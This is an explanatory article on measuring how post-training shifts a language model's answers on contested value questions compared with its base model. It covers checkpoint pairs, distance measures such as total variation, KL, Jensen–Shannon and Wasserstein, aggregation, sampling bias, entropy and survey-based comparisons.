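# Measuring how far post-training shifts a language model from its base model on contested questions

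## What is being compared when a base model is set beside its post-trained version?

A language model is a computer program that reads text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. To write, it draws a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats. In pretraining, the first and longest phase of training, developers run the model over trillions of tokens of web pages, code, papers and other writing. They adjust its weights, the billions of numbers that determine what it computes, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The result is a base model.

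A base model continues text, so whether it answers a question is partly a matter of chance. After the line "Should abortion be legal?" it may produce an opinion or the next item of a questionnaire, since either can follow such a line in real documents. Post-training is all the training that comes after the base model, and it turns that model into an assistant. Developers usually label this post-trained model "chat" or "instruct". Post-training is short compared with the training of the base model. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) report in *Olmo 3* that their 32-billion-parameter model took about 56 days to train, with about 47 days for the base model and nine for post-training.

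A base model and the post-trained model made from it form a model pair. The two often answer differently on questions that divide people by values or politics. Since they share everything up to the end of pretraining, the difference between their answers is the combined effect of all the post-training.

### The stages of post-training

Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Developers collect instructions with good example answers and train the model to imitate the answers. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) describes this as minimising −log π(y | x), averaged over the examples, where π(y | x) is the probability the model assigns to answer y after instruction x. The model is still trained to predict the next token, but on far less text, chosen more carefully.

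Preference optimisation uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one chosen and one rejected. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) trains a separate reward model to predict which answers people prefer, then trains the language model to maximise the predicted reward minus a penalty for moving away from a reference copy of the model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) has no separate reward model. It raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, measuring both against the reference copy. Developers choose a number, β, that controls how strongly training keeps the model close to the reference copy, so β partly determines how far the model's answers shift at this stage, whatever the preference data contain.

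Many recent models also go through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which rewards answers that a program can check, such as the result of a calculation or code that passes its tests.

The order of post-training stages varies between model families. Ettinger and colleagues trained Olmo 3, a family from the Allen Institute for AI, with SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes a Swiss public project that put reinforcement learning before DPO and gave the smaller of its two models a brief final stage of training towards a published charter of principles. A model taken "after DPO" has therefore already had reinforcement learning in Apertus 1.5 but not in Olmo 3. Some base models, including Olmo 3's, have also been trained on instruction data, so they are not a perfectly clean baseline.

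### Contested and factual questions

A contested question is one on which informed people disagree because of their values or political outlook. Bhatia and colleagues contrast "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?" with a question about the current immigration rate, which can be looked up. If a base model and its post-trained version give different immigration rates, at least one of them is wrong, and post-training has made the model better or worse informed. If they differ on whether immigration should stop, there is no agreed answer to check them against, but one can still report each model's position and the distance between them.

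Separating value questions from factual ones takes some work. Bhatia and colleagues started from PRISM, a collection with 8,100 prompts on value-related subjects from people in 75 countries, and found that many of the prompts were purely factual. After filtering, regrouping and rewording, they kept 550 questions on 11 topics. Many real questions mix values and facts. Whether a government should put economic growth ahead of climate action depends on what one values and on what one believes the action would cost, so post-training could change a model's answer by altering either.

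On a contested question, the comparison is between the two models' answer distributions, which are the probabilities each model gives to the possible answers. When answers are written, the options are usually stances, so a distribution might be 0.5 support, 0.3 neutral and 0.2 oppose.

### Direction and magnitude

A base model might give "support" a probability of 0.5 on each of two policy questions where support is the left-wing position. After post-training, the probability might be 0.9 on one question and 0.1 on the other, shifts of +0.4 and −0.4. The average would still be 0.5, so a left–right index built from these two questions would show no lean before or after post-training, even though the model's answers to both had changed greatly.

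The shift direction is the position towards which the answers move, and here the two directions cancel. The shift magnitude is how far the answer distribution moves, whatever the direction, and here it is 0.4 on each question. A model can also shift in a consistent direction by an amount few users would notice, such as 0.03 towards the same side on each of fifty questions. Studies of political bias mostly examine direction. To measure how much post-training changes a model's answers, researchers need the magnitude, and they have to calculate the size of each change with one of several distance formulas before averaging over questions.

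Shifts can also cancel within a single topic, when probability moves from the neutral stance to both sides. Bhatia and colleagues trained models on UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, and recorded how the probability of each stance changed. On abortion, DPO raised support by 0.07 and opposition by 0.06 while neutral answers lost 0.13, so support minus opposition changed by only 0.01. On immigration, PPO moved almost as much probability out of neutral (0.10), but nearly all of it went to support.

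The term "drift magnitude" in Bhatia and colleagues' work is slightly misleading, because the measure can be positive or negative and is closer to a direction of change for each stance. They compute it after averaging over all the questions in a topic, so opposite movements on two questions about immigration can cancel out.

### Why the weights need to be public

Most people use language models through a company's website or programming interface, which gives access only to the post-trained version. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026), a study of whether post-training makes models invent more references, explains that the effect of post-training in closed models therefore can't be separated from other differences between models. A closed assistant could be compared with another developer's open base model, but the training text, size and architecture would also differ, and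 no statistical method could separate their effects from that of post-training. The study therefore ran its main tests on three families of open checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights at a given point in training), each with a base model and three later stages.

Public weights also let a researcher compute the exact probability of every token that could begin the answer, in a single pass through the model. A commercial interface often returns only finished text or the probabilities of a few top tokens, in which case the researcher has to estimate the probabilities by asking the question many times and counting the answers. If the model is evenly split on a question, a hundred repetitions give a standard error of about 0.05, which is as large as several of the drifts that Bhatia and colleagues report.

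The comparison also requires control over the prompt, because a prompt can rely on conventions the base model hasn't learned. Assistants are usually prompted through a chat template, whose special tokens and role markers show where the user's message ends and the reply begins. A base model has usually never learned what these markers mean. *Enhancing Diffusion Language Models with Autoregressive Post-Training Weights* (2026) reports an extreme case in which one base model's internal entries for the chat markers were exactly zero, so it wrote out the role labels as ordinary text and repeated them. Even plain wording can assume post-training. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) avoids the phrase "I believe the answer is" when it compares a base model with its assistant version, because the convention that "I" is the user and "you" is the model comes from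 post-training.

Anyone with both sets of weights can keep the prompt format fixed by giving both models the same plain text. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) gave every model, base or post-trained, six worked examples followed by the item to judge, with no chat template. It also collected the post-trained models' answers in ordinary chat use, but used their plain-text answers for the comparison with the base models.

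### Which pairs exist

The most useful model families include a checkpoint for every stage, so one can see at which stage the answers moved. The Allen Institute for AI has done the most to provide these. Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues (2025), in *2 OLMo 2 Furious*, released weights, training data, code and thousands of intermediate checkpoints, and the institute did the same for Olmo 3 at the end of 2025. Its Tülu 3 models were made by applying an open post-training recipe to Meta's Llama 3.1 base models. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) lists the exact chain of releases for several of these families and records an identifying hash for each file, so others can load the identical model later. Apertus 1.5 joined these families in October 2026.

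Other developers release only the base model and the final post-trained model, with no checkpoints in between. *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (Oh, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) covers 14 such pairs, drawn from Google's Gemma 4, Mistral's Ministral 3 and two generations of Alibaba's Qwen. In the table, B stands for billions of parameters.

| Family | Sizes | Public checkpoints | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
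| OLMo 2 | 1B, 7B, 13B, 32B | base, SFT, DPO, final | *Answering in the User's Variety* |
| Olmo 3 and 3.1 | 7B, 32B | base, SFT, DPO, final | *Answering in the User's Variety* |
| Tülu 3 on Llama 3.1 | 8B, 70B | base, SFT, preference-optimised, final | *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* |
| Apertus 1.5 | 8B | base, SFT, reinforcement learning, DPO, final | Xu and colleagues |
| Apertus 1.5 | 70B | base, SFT, reinforcement learning, final | Xu and colleagues |
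| Gemma 4, Ministral 3, Qwen3.5 | up to 35B | base, final | Oh and colleagues |

*No Second Run* (2026) also lists NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Nano and Nemotron 3.5 Lightning and Moonshot AI's Kimi Linear among recent models with an available base checkpoint.

Model names don't always show which base model a post-trained model came from. *Coopshift* (2026), which follows seven model lineages through base, SFT and a later aligned checkpoint, points out that the developers of InternLM2 released two pretrained 7B models. The SFT version was trained from one of them, and the other had additional pretraining. Anyone who compares the SFT version with the wrong base model will count that extra pretraining as an effect of post-training. A base model can also have several descendants. Ettinger and colleagues made three kinds of model from Olmo 3 Base: one that reasons at length before answering, one that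 answers directly, and one trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base. Each forms its own pair with that base, and there is no reason to expect the same shift in all three.

Several prominent open models were released without a base version. Ettinger and colleagues note that Qwen 3 32B lacks one, although smaller Qwen 3 models have theirs. Qwen's collection page for Qwen3.6, from April 2026, lists two models and their compressed copies but no base checkpoint. OpenAI released only post-trained versions of the two open-weight models in *Introducing gpt-oss*, from August 2025. Google's developers built DiffusionGemma from a Gemma 4 model that was already an assistant, and they published no base checkpoint for DiffusionGemma.

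As a result, the measurements lag behind the models that people use. The stage-by-stage families go up to only 70 billion parameters, while Qwen released a Qwen3.8 model with 2.4 trillion in August 2026. Results from the pairs may carry over to models of that size, but nobody can check this directly without the base weights.

### What the difference includes

Post-training teaches a model to follow instructions, keep to a format, write in a certain style and decline some requests. Developers may also use it to shape the model's values. The difference between a base model and its post-trained version reflects all of these changes. According to the superficial alignment hypothesis, an influential view, a model learns what it knows in pretraining, and post-training mainly teaches it the format and style in which to respond. If that is right, a large shift on a contested question might be only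 weak evidence about values.

Post-training changes answers even to questions that have nothing to do with values. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) asked six base models and their post-trained versions whether German texts came from a person or an AI. On average, post-training made the answers worse at telling the two apart. But it corrected answers that several base models had got wrong about whether negated statements were true. When told how common AI texts were, base models adjusted their answers by less than the figure warranted, and most post-trained models by more. If this overreaction extends to contested questions, which Laubrock did not test, a slanted phrase in the question could shift the answers of a base model and its post-trained version by different amounts, and the gap would look like a difference of opinion.

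The Apertus project is a rare case where deliberate value training can be compared with ordinary preference training, because Xu and colleagues score their models on agreement with the project's charter. On the 70B model, preference training for general qualities such as helpfulness and honesty raised that score by 21.3 points, although the charter was not part of the training signal. Training on the charter itself added only 2.4% when the team later reran that stage with correct settings, though the gain on the 8B model was larger. The general training also raised the 70B model's chat score by 25.9 points and cut degenerate outputs from 10.6% to 3.3%, so some of the apparent gain in values may come from better-written answers.

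For most pairs, we can't tell which part of post-training caused a shift. Oh and colleagues note that the developers of the 14 pairs they studied have not fully disclosed their training recipes, so the shares of SFT, preference optimisation and reinforcement learning are unknown. Checkpoints from successive stages can narrow the cause to one stage, but a single stage can mix many kinds of data. The preference-training prompts for Apertus 1.5, for example, include mathematics, code, multilingual chat and safety.

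## How is the distance between two sets of answers calculated?

Suppose that a questionnaire offers four degrees of agreement with a policy, and that a model pair gives these probabilities (the numbers are invented):

| Answer | Score | Base model | Post-trained model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly disagree | 1 | 0.30 | 0.05 | −0.25 |
| Disagree | 2 | 0.25 | 0.15 | −0.10 |
| Agree | 3 | 0.25 | 0.70 | +0.45 |
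| Strongly agree | 4 | 0.20 | 0.10 | −0.10 |

Several formulas turn two such columns into one number, and they can rank the same shifts differently. Below, P is the base model's answer distribution and Q is the post-trained model's. The probabilities that P and Q give to answer i are pᵢ and qᵢ.

### Total variation

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|

Ignoring their signs, the four changes add up to 0.90. This sum counts any probability that moves between answers twice, once as a loss and once as a gain, so we halve it to get 0.45. In the example, 45% of the probability moved from one answer to another.

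Total variation runs from 0, for identical distributions, to 1, when the two models have no answer in common. Gibbs and Su (2002), in *On Choosing and Bounding Probability Metrics*, describe it as the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to any group of answers. Here that group is "agree" alone. They also warn that some authors leave out the halving. Without it, this pair would score 0.90.

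Total variation does not depend on the order of the answers. Moving 0.20 of the probability from "disagree" to "agree" gives the same distance as moving it from one end of the scale to the other.

The highest possible score also depends on the base model. It is 1 minus the smallest probability in the base distribution, so the maximum in the example is 0.80. A base model that is evenly split between two answers can't shift by more than 0.50. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026), a study of how models pick numbers, reports a score close to the maximum. With 30 numbers to choose from, no distribution can be further than 0.967 from an even spread, and the post-trained version of Gemma 3 4B scored 0.966. Averaging total variation over questions with different numbers of options therefore mixes scores with different maximums.

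### Kullback–Leibler divergence

KL(Q ‖ P) = Σ qᵢ log(qᵢ / pᵢ)

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence takes the logarithm of the ratio between each answer's two probabilities, then averages these logarithms using the first distribution's probabilities as weights. The result is in bits with base-2 logarithms and in nats with natural logarithms, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. In the example, KL(Q ‖ P) is 0.70 bits (0.49 nats). The reverse, KL(P ‖ Q), uses the base model's probabilities as weights and is 0.79 bits (0.55 nats).

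*Bootstrap Methods for the Empirical Study of Decision-Making and Information Flows* (DeDeo, Hawkins and colleagues, 2013) interprets KL as the rate at which evidence accumulates. Suppose someone reads independent answers from the post-trained model without knowing which of the two models wrote them. Each answer gives them, on average, 0.70 bits of evidence that it was the post-trained model. After ten answers, the odds would typically be about 128 to 1 in favour of that model.

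KL(Q ‖ P) is large when the post-trained model often gives answers that the base model hardly ever gave. KL(P ‖ Q) is large when the post-trained model drops answers that the base model gave often, as with "strongly disagree" in the example. If a paper reports "the KL divergence" without the direction, readers can't tell which of these changes it measures. The penalty that keeps a model near its reference copy in PPO usually uses the first direction and is calculated over whole texts.

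KL has no upper limit. If the base model had given "agree" a probability of 0.01 instead of 0.25, that answer alone would contribute 0.70 × log₂(0.70 / 0.01), or about 4.3 bits. At 0.0001 it would contribute 8.9 bits, and each further tenfold drop would add another 2.3 bits. Between 0.01 and 0.0001, total variation would rise only from 0.69 to just under 0.70. The difference between those two probabilities can account for half of the KL score, even though a user would have to ask the base model the question hundreds of times to notice it.

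Probabilities computed from a model's weights are never exactly zero, so KL stays finite, though it is sometimes enormous. Counts from sampled answers are often zero, and KL becomes infinite if one model gave an answer that the other never did. DeDeo and colleagues point out that sparse sampling produces such cases by accident. The usual fix is to add a small number to every count, but the result then depends on the number chosen. If a base model said "agree" in none of 100 samples, adding 1 to each count gives a contribution of about 4.3 bits, and adding 0.01 gives about 8.9.

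Commercial interfaces can create a similar problem. In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) could see only the five most likely tokens from OpenAI's models. They gave each missing answer either the leftover probability or the smallest probability they observed, whichever was lower. This is a reasonable estimate, but KL is very sensitive to how small probabilities are estimated.

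### Jensen–Shannon distance

JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M), where M = ½ (P + Q)

Jensen–Shannon divergence compares each model with the average of the two, which in the example is (0.175, 0.20, 0.475, 0.15). The average gives some probability to every answer that either model gives, so the result can't become infinite. It lies between 0 and 1 bit and is the same whichever model comes first. In the example it is 0.17 bits. If someone tossed a coin to choose between the models and showed a reader one answer from the chosen model, the reader would gain, on average, 0.17 of the 1 bit needed to identify the model.

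The Jensen–Shannon distance, here 0.42, is the square root of the divergence. Many authors use the two names interchangeably, and some use natural logarithms, which give a divergence of 0.12 and a distance of 0.35. So four numbers can describe the same pair of models. *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), a study of whether models give in to group pressure, avoids the confusion by printing the formula and the unit.

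The divergence also understates small shifts. A move from an even split to 60–40 scores 0.007 bits and a move to 70–30 scores 0.030, so doubling the shift gives about four times the score. Taking the square root largely removes this effect, giving scores of 0.09 and 0.17. Like total variation and KL, both versions give the same result regardless of the order in which the answers are listed.

### Wasserstein distance

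W(P, Q) = Σ |Fᵢ − Gᵢ|

Here Fᵢ and Gᵢ are cumulative probabilities, the chance that each model gives answer i or a lower one. They are 0.30, 0.55, 0.80 and 1 for the base model, and 0.05, 0.20, 0.90 and 1 for the post-trained model. The gaps are 0.25, 0.35, 0.10 and 0, which add up to a Wasserstein distance of 0.70 scale points.

The same figure is the least movement needed to turn one distribution into the other, where movement is the amount of probability times the number of steps it moves. Turning the base model's distribution into the post-trained model's means moving 0.25 up two steps from "strongly disagree" to "agree", 0.10 up one step from "disagree", and 0.10 down one step from "strongly agree". The total is 0.50 + 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.70.

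The mean answer rises from 2.35 to 2.85. This change of 0.5 is smaller than the Wasserstein distance because the downward step cancels part of the upward movement. The change in the mean can never exceed the Wasserstein distance, and the two are equal only when all the probability can move in one direction.

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues chose this measure in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023) because most survey answers have an order. If everyone in a population answers "a great deal", a model that always says "a fair amount" is closer to them than one that always says "not at all". Total variation gives both models a distance of 1, and KL doesn't distinguish them either.

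On a scale with N answers, the Wasserstein distance runs from 0 to N − 1. Santurkar and colleagues divide by N − 1 so that long and short scales count equally, which would turn a distance of 0.70 on a four-answer scale into 0.23. With only two answers, the Wasserstein distance and total variation are equal.

The weak point of this method is how it numbers the answers. Scoring them from 1 to 4 treats the step from "disagree" to "agree" as equal to the step from "agree" to "strongly agree", which is doubtful because only the first moves to the other side of the question. Some questions have answers with no order, such as which of three taxes to cut. Others end with an option such as "neither", which Santurkar and colleagues score as the average of the other options. They leave refusals out of the calculation and compare them separately.

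The choice of measure can change a conclusion. In *Emulate or Estimate?*, Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026) had base models answer survey questions as if they were members of the public. The models came closer to the real answers than an even spread did in 20 of 21 comparisons by Wasserstein distance, but in only 11 by total variation. Their errors mostly put probability on answers next to the right ones, and only Wasserstein distance counts such errors as smaller than those further away.

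### Difference in log-odds

log(qᵢ / (1 − qᵢ)) − log(pᵢ / (1 − pᵢ))

The odds of an answer are its probability divided by the probability of all other answers. "Agree" goes from odds of 1 to 3 to odds of 7 to 3, a sevenfold rise, so the difference in log-odds is the natural logarithm of 7, or 1.95. This difference can be any positive or negative number, so it shows direction as well as size. It describes one answer at a time and doesn't show how the remaining probability is spread. On a four-point scale, merging the answers on each side first is often more useful. The combined probability of the two "agree" answers goes from 0.45 to 0.80, a difference in log-odds of 1.59.

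For "strongly disagree" the difference is −2.10. By this measure, the fall of 0.25 in its probability is a bigger change than the rise of 0.45 for "agree", because the log-odds curve gets steeper towards 0 and 1. A rise from 0.50 to 0.51 adds 0.04 to the log-odds, while an equal rise in probability from 0.001 to 0.011 adds 2.4. Ratios present a similar problem in medical statistics. *What's the Risk*, a guide to using ratios, points out that going from 0.1% to 0.2% and from 45% to 90% both double the risk.

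There is still a good case for using log-odds. A language model computes a score for each token and converts the scores into probabilities. If training raises the score of one answer by a fixed amount and leaves the others alone, the answer's log-odds rise by exactly that amount whatever their starting value, while the change in its probability depends on where it started. Log-odds are therefore suited to measuring how much training raised or lowered an answer's score, and total variation to measuring how different the answers will look to users.

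### Comparing three distributions at once

| Measure | Range | Value in the example | Uses the order of answers | Obeys the triangle inequality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0 to 1 | 0.45 | no | yes |
| KL(Q ‖ P) | 0 to infinity | 0.70 bits | no | no |
| KL(P ‖ Q) | 0 to infinity | 0.79 bits | no | no |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | 0 to 1 bit | 0.17 bits | no | no |
| Jensen–Shannon distance | 0 to 1 | 0.42 | no | yes |
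| Wasserstein distance | 0 to 3 on this scale | 0.70 scale points | yes | yes |
| Log-odds of "agree" | unlimited both ways | +1.95 | no | yes, without its sign |

(That KL(Q ‖ P) and the Wasserstein distance both come to 0.70 is a coincidence.)

The triangle inequality says that the distance from A to C is never more than the distance from A to B plus the distance from B to C. Osán, Bussandri and Lamberti (2017), in *Monoparametric family of metrics derived from classical Jensen-Shannon divergence*, explain that the square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence obeys this rule but the divergence itself does not. This matters when a model family has checkpoints for every stage. For example, if a base model always supports a policy, the SFT version is evenly split and the final version always opposes it, the divergence is 0.31 bits for each stage but 1 bit from base to final, so the stages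 seem to account for only 62% of the total change. Total variation is 0.50 for each stage and 1 from base to final.

The rule also means that the distance between two models can be anything from the difference between their distances to the public up to the sum of those distances. Suppose the public's answers to the example question were (0.175, 0.20, 0.475, 0.15), exactly halfway between the two models. Both models would then have a total variation of 0.225 from the public, and a study that looked only at this figure would report that post-training had changed nothing, even though the models are 0.45 apart.

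This lets us calculate limits on the shift from studies that measured something else. When Grief-Albert and colleagues asked the 7B Olmo 3 pair to estimate how the public would answer, the average total variation from the real survey was 0.278 for the base model and 0.285 for the post-trained one, so the average distance between the two models must be between 0.007 and 0.563. When the same models answered as members of the public, the figures were 0.248 and 0.372, so the average distance between them must be at least 0.124.

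The same reasoning applies to a change in distance from an even spread, which *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* reports for its 15 model pairs. For SmolLM2-1.7B, this distance rose by 0.115, from 0.145 to 0.260. The shift between the two versions could be as small as 0.115, or as large as 0.405 if they favour different numbers. For Gemma 3 4B, the distance rose by 0.831, so the shift was large whichever numbers the base model preferred.

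Similar limits also relate different measures to each other. Total variation is never more than the square root of half the KL divergence in nats (Pinsker's inequality). In the example, this gives a limit of 0.49, compared with the actual value of 0.45. On a four-point scale, the Wasserstein distance is always between one and three times the total variation. Readers can use these limits to check roughly whether two papers that use different measures agree.

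### Combining many questions

To keep opposite shifts from canceling out, a study with many questions has to calculate the distance for each question and then average those distances. Averaging the answers first can hide some of the shift, and how much it hides depends on the distance measure.

A second question that mirrors the first shows the difference. The base model gives (0.20, 0.25, 0.25, 0.30) and the post-trained model gives (0.10, 0.70, 0.15, 0.05), so this time the answers move towards "disagree".

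| Measure | Average of the two distances | Distance between the averaged answers |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| Wasserstein distance | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| Change in the mean answer | 0.50, ignoring signs | 0 |

Averaging the two questions' answers before measuring the distance removes the change in the mean and halves the Wasserstein distance. Only the part of the shift that both questions share remains, a move from the ends of the scale towards the middle. Averaging first can hide a shift but can't create one, because the distance between averages is never larger than the average of the distances. This holds for total variation, KL, Jensen–Shannon and Wasserstein.

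*Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto, 2024) averages the distances for individual questions when comparing models with survey answers. To show direction as well, a study can add the average signed change in the mean.

An average distance of 0.10 could come from a hundred questions that each moved by 0.10, or from ten that reversed completely and ninety that didn't move. A median or a plot of all the distances would distinguish these two cases. Averages of KL divergence need the most care, because one question with a near-zero probability for an answer can outweigh all the others.

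### Why small samples make distances too large

If two models have the same answer distribution, the true distance between them is 0. But a hundred answers from each will almost never give identical counts, and because a distance can't be negative, any chance difference raises the estimate above 0. If both models had the base distribution from the example, the estimated total variation would average about 0.18 with 30 answers each, 0.10 with 100, and 0.07 with 200, which is the number of calls per condition in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026).

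Averaging over a thousand questions makes the estimate steadier but doesn't remove the bias, so the estimate settles on 0.10 instead of 0. But on a question where the true total variation is 0.45, as in the example, 100 answers from each model give almost exactly 0.45 on average, because chance rarely reverses the sign of such large changes. Small samples therefore inflate the measured distance mainly on questions where the answers barely changed, which makes the effects of post-training look more uniform than they are.

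Meister and colleagues measured how large the problem was in their benchmark. They drew 30 answers at random from the real survey distribution and compared them with that same distribution. The average total variation was 0.115, so even a model that imitated the distribution perfectly would have scored that much. GPT-4 scored 0.278 when asked to write out 30 answers.

The bias shrinks as the number of sampled answers grows. According to *Distributed clustering in partially overlapping feature spaces* (2025), the expected total variation between a sample of N answers and the true distribution is at most ½√(b/N), where b is the number of possible answers. For four options and 100 samples, this limit is 0.10, and halving it takes four times as many samples. The bias in KL divergence shrinks faster. *Concentration Inequalities for the Empirical Distribution of Discrete Distributions* (Mardia,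 Jiao and colleagues, 2018) shows that for large samples, the KL divergence of the sample from the true distribution averages about (b − 1)/(2N) nats. This is 0.015 in the same case, and four times as many samples cut it to a quarter.

This kind of bias can reverse a finding. *Measuring Group Differences in High-Dimensional Choices* (Gentzkow, Shapiro and Taddy, 2019) studied how differently Republicans and Democrats speak in the US Congress. With the standard estimate, the parties' language was no further apart in recent years than in the past. After correction, the chance of correctly guessing a speaker's party from one minute of speech rose from 54% in the 1870s to 73% in 2007–2009. Their case was extreme, with half a million phrases to choose from, but Gentzkow, Shapiro and Taddy note that the bias affects any measure that treats observed shares as true probabilities.

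Reading the probabilities of the answer letters from public weights avoids the bias, but written answers have to be sampled. Gentzkow and colleagues shuffled the party labels among the speakers and recalculated the difference between the parties, which shows how large a difference arises by chance alone. Shuffling the model labels among answers from two models in the same way gives one component of the noise floor. DeDeo and colleagues instead drew new samples from the observed answers, measured how much the Jensen–Shannon divergence rose on average, and subtracted that rise from the original estimate. They could not do this for KL, because some of the new samples would make it infinite.

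## Does post-training change the typical answer or the range of answers?

Post-training can move a model's answers in two ways. It can change which answer the model favours, or it can keep the favourite and concentrate more of the probability on it. A distance measure doesn't tell these apart. Suppose that two developers post-train the same base model, and that the models answer a question about a new tax as follows (the numbers are invented):

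| Model | Support | Neutral | Oppose | Total variation from base | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | – | 1.03 nats |
| First developer's | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 1.03 nats |
| Second developer's | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.60 nats |

Entropy, −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, measures how evenly the probability is spread across the answers. With three possible answers, it runs from 0, when the model always gives the same one, to 1.10 nats, when all three are equally likely. The first developer swapped the probabilities of support and opposition, which changed the typical answer but not the range. The second developer's model ranks the answers in the same order as the base model, but its range is much narrower.

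Narrowing can also look like a change of opinion. In the second developer's model, support minus opposition rises from 0.30 to 0.76, which a political index would show as a large move towards support. Sampling from the base model at a temperature of about 0.31 has the same effect without any further training. Temperature divides the model's scores before they become probabilities, which is equivalent to raising each probability to the power of 1 divided by the temperature, then rescaling so that they add up to 1. Temperatures below 1 make the likely answers more likely, but no temperature changes the order in which the answers rank.

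Researchers can therefore use temperature to separate a change in the typical answer from a change in the range of answers. They can adjust the base model's temperature until its entropy equals the post-trained model's, then measure the remaining distance between the two. Here that distance would be 0.30 for the first developer's model and almost 0 for the second's.

### Early comparisons with public opinion

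In 2023, Santurkar and colleagues made an early comparison using OpinionQA, a set of 1,498 multiple-choice questions from 15 American polls by the Pew Research Center. They put the questions to four base models and five models tuned on human feedback, all from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. Each model's score was 1 minus the scaled Wasserstein distance between its answers and people's, averaged over the questions, so a perfect match would score 1.

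OpenAI's base model davinci scored 0.772 for similarity to very conservative Americans' answers and 0.768 for similarity to very liberal Americans' answers. For text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had tuned with reinforcement learning on human feedback, the scores were 0.661 and 0.711. Both scores fell, as one would expect if the range of answers had narrowed, since a model that almost always gives the same answer can't match a group whose members disagree. But the score fell by 0.111 for very conservative people and only 0.057 for very liberal ones, so the typical answer probably moved as well.

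The tuned model, text-davinci-003, usually gave one option a probability above 0.99. To see which political group's views these choices matched, Santurkar and colleagues sharpened each group's real answers until the most common answer dominated, then compared them with the model's answers again. On contentious topics, the model came close to the sharpened answers of liberals and moderates. For example, it gave Joe Biden an approval rating of over 99%. On religion, however, its answers were closest to those of conservatives.

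AI21's tuned model moved much less. Its score against very conservative people was 0.778, compared with 0.805 for the company's base model of the same size class, and its score against very liberal people hardly changed. Neither company had published its weights, and Santurkar and colleagues warn that the descriptions of the models were incomplete, so the tuned models may not have been made from the base models they are compared with.

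Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, extended the method beyond the United States. Their dataset, GlobalOpinionQA, contains 2,556 questions from Pew's Global Attitudes surveys and the World Values Survey. They tested one post-trained model from Anthropic. When asked to choose between a good democracy and a strong economy, the model gave the economy a probability of 1.35%, whereas 41% of Americans and 83% of Russians chose it in the surveys. The study did not test a base model, so its results show that the model's range of answers was narrow, but not whether post-training caused this.

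A prompt could change the model's typical answer without making its range of answers realistic. By default, the model assigned a 0.8% probability to the answer that sex between unmarried adults is morally unacceptable. When told to answer as someone from Russia, it assigned that answer 74%, though only about 31% of Russians hold that view. Durmus and colleagues also varied the amount of training on human feedback and were surprised to find no strong effect on whose opinions the answers resembled.

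### Closer to people, or only more spread out?

Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, compared base and post-trained models. They used 741 questions from GlobalOpinionQA and the 120 statements in the Machine Personality Inventory, such as "Make friends easily", which people rate as accurate or inaccurate descriptions of themselves. They averaged each model's probabilities for the answer letters over five prompts, then computed the Jensen–Shannon distance between those averages and the distribution of people's answers.

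The table gives the results for American respondents. In each cell, the base model comes first and the post-trained model second. Alpaca and Tulu are both built on the first LLaMA.

| Models | Distance from Americans | Distance after shuffling | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, Alpaca | 0.38, 0.41 | 0.45, 0.50 | 1.38, 1.15 |
| LLaMA, Tulu | 0.38, 0.52 | 0.45, 0.62 | 1.38, 0.67 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.43, 0.56 | 0.51, 0.66 | 1.20, 0.61 |
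| Llama 2 13B | 0.37, 0.53 | 0.51, 0.67 | 1.19, 0.51 |
| Gemma 7B | 0.36, 0.52 | 0.45, 0.61 | 1.40, 0.81 |
| GPT-3 | 0.40, 0.42 | 0.50, 0.59 | 1.24, 0.76 |

Every post-trained model's answers were further from Americans' answers than its base model's were, and the same was true for Japanese and German respondents. On the personality inventory, the only exception was the GPT-3 pair, which may not be a base model and its post-trained version, since Sorensen and colleagues could not confirm that OpenAI had made one from the other. Entropy fell in every case except for that pair on the inventory, where it rose from 0.82 to 0.90. Americans' answers to the GlobalOpinionQA questions had an average entropy of 0.99. The base models' answers were more evenly spread than that, and those of every post-trained model except Alpaca were less evenly spread.

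A spread-out distribution is never very far from any other distribution. If the public splits 70–30 on a question, a model that always answers 50–50 has a total variation distance of 0.20 from the public, even though its answers carry no information about public opinion. A model that gives the majority's answer 95% of the time is 0.25 away, and one that gives the minority's answer 95% of the time is 0.65 away. Base models could therefore appear closer to the public just because their answers are more spread out, and some of that spread may be little more than random guessing.

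Sorensen and colleagues tested whether the base models were closer to people because they favored the answers people prefer. They randomly shuffled each model's probabilities among the possible answers, which leaves the entropy unchanged but destroys any information about which answers people prefer. If that information explained the base models' advantage, shuffling should have removed it. On the American questions, the advantage stayed the same or grew in all six comparisons. Sorensen and colleagues conclude only that entropy accounts for some of the similarity, but their results seem to support the stronger claim that the difference in entropy is enough to produce the whole gap.

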